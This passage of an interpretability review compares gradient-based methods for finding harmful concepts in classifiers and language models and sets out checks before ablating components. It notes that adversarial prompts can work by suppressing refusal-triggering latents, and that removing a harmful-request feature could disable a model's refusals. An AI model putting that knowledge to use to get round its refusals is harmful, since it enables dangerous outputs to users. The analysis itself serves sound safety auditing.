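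| Study | What the score used | Where the researchers measured the effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Gradient of the model's answer times the edit | The same answer | Right direction in 91–97% of single ablations |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | Scores for a sentiment probe, averaged over reviews | GPT-2's preference between two words | Weak correlation with size, none with direction |
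| Tiwari and colleagues | Size of the gradient of the model's answer, without activation | The same answer | Top 16 latents changed 5.4% of answers |

The tasks differ too. Naming a capital has one right answer, while many parts of a model may affect how it continues a movie review. Nobody has compared these scores on the same latents and task, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement would remain. A useful first test would repeat the movie-review experiment with gradients of GPT-2's own preference between the two words.

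### Concepts that change when errors are corrected

Removing an influential component can make a model's behaviour worse. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated 16 of the shared latents, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The ablation changed the model's answers but did not make it honest, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

Researchers working on image classifiers have proposed gradient criteria specifically for finding harmful concepts, meaning ones that contribute to errors. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues looked for misleading cues. In one of their datasets, 95% of the training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so a classifier can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird.

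Their method first splits a layer's activations into a small number of concepts, using a factorisation in which every concept's activation is zero or positive. For each misclassified image, it moves the activations a step in the direction that reduces the error, and checks which concepts switch on or off. The score for a concept and a class is

S = ½(E_FN + E_FP)

E_FN covers false negatives, such as waterbirds that the classifier missed. It is the share of these images in which the concept is active after the step minus the share before. E_FP covers false positives, such as landbirds that the classifier labelled as waterbirds, and is the share before the step minus the share after.

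Suppose a water concept is active in 10% of missed waterbirds before the step and 80% after it, so E_FN is 0.7. Among landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, the share falls from 90% to 30%, so E_FP is 0.6. The score is 0.65, above the researchers' cut-off of 0.55.

The reasoning is that a missed waterbird still looks like a waterbird, so the evidence it lacks is probably in the background. Similarly, a landbird labelled as a waterbird has the wrong shape for one, so the background probably caused the mistake. This reasoning fails if the classifier missed the waterbird because it was small or hidden. The correction could then add a legitimate concept for the bird's shape.

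The researchers then removed all the flagged concepts and measured accuracy in the worst-performing combination of class and cue, such as waterbirds on land.

| Dataset | Original | Flagged concepts removed | Same number of random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The result for birds is convincing. For hair colour, where the misleading cue was gender, the random removals had a standard error of 17.9 points, so the advantage of removing the flagged concepts could be chance. Those concepts seemed to track features such as hair length and eye make-up more than gender itself.

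Removing a misleading concept can lower accuracy, as it did with the digits. The extended version of *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* reports that the method correctly found concepts related to colour, the misleading cue. Removing them probably lowered accuracy because they also contained information about the shapes of the digits. The method also flagged one or two concepts on average in classifiers trained on digits without any colour bias.

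Retraining works much better when the developer has labels for the misleading cue. Earlier methods that used these labels reached 87% to 93% accuracy on the group of birds they classified least accurately, though with a larger network.

### Concepts that contribute to confusion

*Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate model instead. Its method, CBM-HNMU, finds classes that an image classifier often confuses, such as two kinds of flower, then fits a linear model to imitate the classifier on those classes. The linear model's inputs are scores for concepts that a language model has listed, such as "oval petals".

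The method makes two lists of harmful concepts for each class. The first ranks concepts by how much they count against the class when it is correct, and the second by how much they support it when it is incorrect. For both lists, the method multiplies a concept's score by its weight and by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight. In a linear surrogate this gradient is the concept's score s, so the contribution is s²w, with the sign reversed for the first list. For example, a concept with a score of 0.2 and a weight of −0.5 for the correct class contributes 0.02 in the first list.

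The method adds up these contributions over the validation images and sets the weights of the top concepts on each list to zero. It then trains the original classifier to match the corrected surrogate on the confused classes. This is closer to deletion with refitting than to ablation, because the network's own weights change.

Accuracy rose by up to 2.64 percentage points, and by about one point on average. In six comparisons, removing the chosen concepts raised accuracy by an average of 0.72 points, while removing random concepts raised it by 0.30. About two fifths of the improvement therefore did not depend on choosing the right concepts, and may have come from the extra training. In a separate study, 30 volunteers tended to agree that the chosen concepts were plausible sources of confusion, but their ratings cannot show that the classifier used those concepts.

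### A feature that recognises harmful requests

A language model's refusals are a hard test for both criteria. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, this feature had the highest attribution score for the word "cannot" in the refusal. An auditor who saw only the texts that activate the feature might want to remove it.

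*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other models. Latents for harmful concepts trigger later latents that produce the refusal, and some adversarial prompts work by suppressing them. Templeton and colleagues caution that the existence of such features does not show that a model is dangerous, since a model can represent the concept of lying without producing lies.

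Nobody has applied either image criterion to this feature, but we can calculate a score for a hypothetical case. If refusal is the class, the false negatives are harmful requests that the model answered, and the false positives are harmless requests that it refused, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Suppose correcting the errors makes the feature active in 90% of the false negatives, up from 20%, and in 10% of the false positives, down from 90%. Vitry and colleagues' score would be ½(0.7 + 0.8) = 0.75, well above the cut-off, yet removing the feature could disable the model's refusals.

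The criterion fails here because it depends on the legitimate evidence already being active in a false negative. For refusal, that evidence is the recognition of harm, which an adversarial prompt can suppress. If the auditor treats compliance as the class instead, the false negatives and false positives swap and the score becomes −0.75. The score measures the feature's role in the decision, and the auditor still has to judge whether that role is harmful.

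Xiong and colleagues' criterion could make the same mistake because it keeps its two lists separate. Suppose the feature contributes 0.5 toward refusal on each request. Over 100 correct refusals, its total on the first list is −50, which means it helped. Over ten mistaken refusals, its total on the second list is +5. If no other concept has a higher total on that second list, the method would remove the feature, although it helped ten times as much as it hurt.

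Even a net total would treat all errors as equally serious. Refusing to explain how to stop a computer process is a nuisance, while giving instructions for making a weapon could lead to deaths. The auditor has to decide how much each error counts. In OpenAI's health case, the signed comparison would at least give the feature the correct sign, since the feature favors a refusal over a harmful reply. A ranking by absolute value would not distinguish it from a feature with the opposite effect.

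### Checks before removing a component

Testing a component on the prompts used to select it exaggerates its importance. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on half of their statements and tested them on the held-out half. Ablating the shared latents changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for latents that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0% for random latents. The three groups were in the same order as before, but the difference between the first two was modest.

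A random split does not help if both halves have the same misleading pattern. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of correcting image classifiers when data were scarce. They found that the validation sets had too few examples that broke the pattern for reliable model selection. For refusal, the held-out prompts should include harmful requests in innocent language and harmless requests in alarming language. The auditor also needs enough of these prompts, because even if none of 300 independent prompts produces a harmful reply after the ablation, the true rate could still be about 1%.

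Random control components should match the chosen ones in number and typical activation, as in the group ablations on Gemma-2-2B. The comparison should also account for the size of the edit. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing the latents most aligned with the probe reduced the activation's length by 13.9%, compared with 5.7% for the shared latents. Removing the shared latents still changed twice as many answers, so a larger disturbance cannot explain their effect.

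The number of controls limits the strength of the evidence. With 20 random groups as controls, a group that does more damage than all of them has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.05, which is the smallest possible. That is reasonable evidence for one group chosen in advance, but far too weak for a group selected as the best of several thousand.

An auditor should also measure side effects, including changes in behaviour that the original prompts did not cover. Tiwari and colleagues confirmed that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, which rules out a general breakdown on that task but not damage to other abilities. For the feature that recognises harmful requests, a test of general knowledge might show no change, while a test of refusals would reveal the problem.

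Measuring the effect of removing different numbers of components is also useful. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, ablating 96 shared latents changed 31% of answers, but ablating all 126 changed only 10%, because the last 30 pushed the answers in the opposite direction.

Removal also has to be better than the alternatives. If the feature for harmful requests causes too many mistaken refusals, the developers could train the model on harmless requests that contain alarming words and keep the feature as a warning signal for a monitor.
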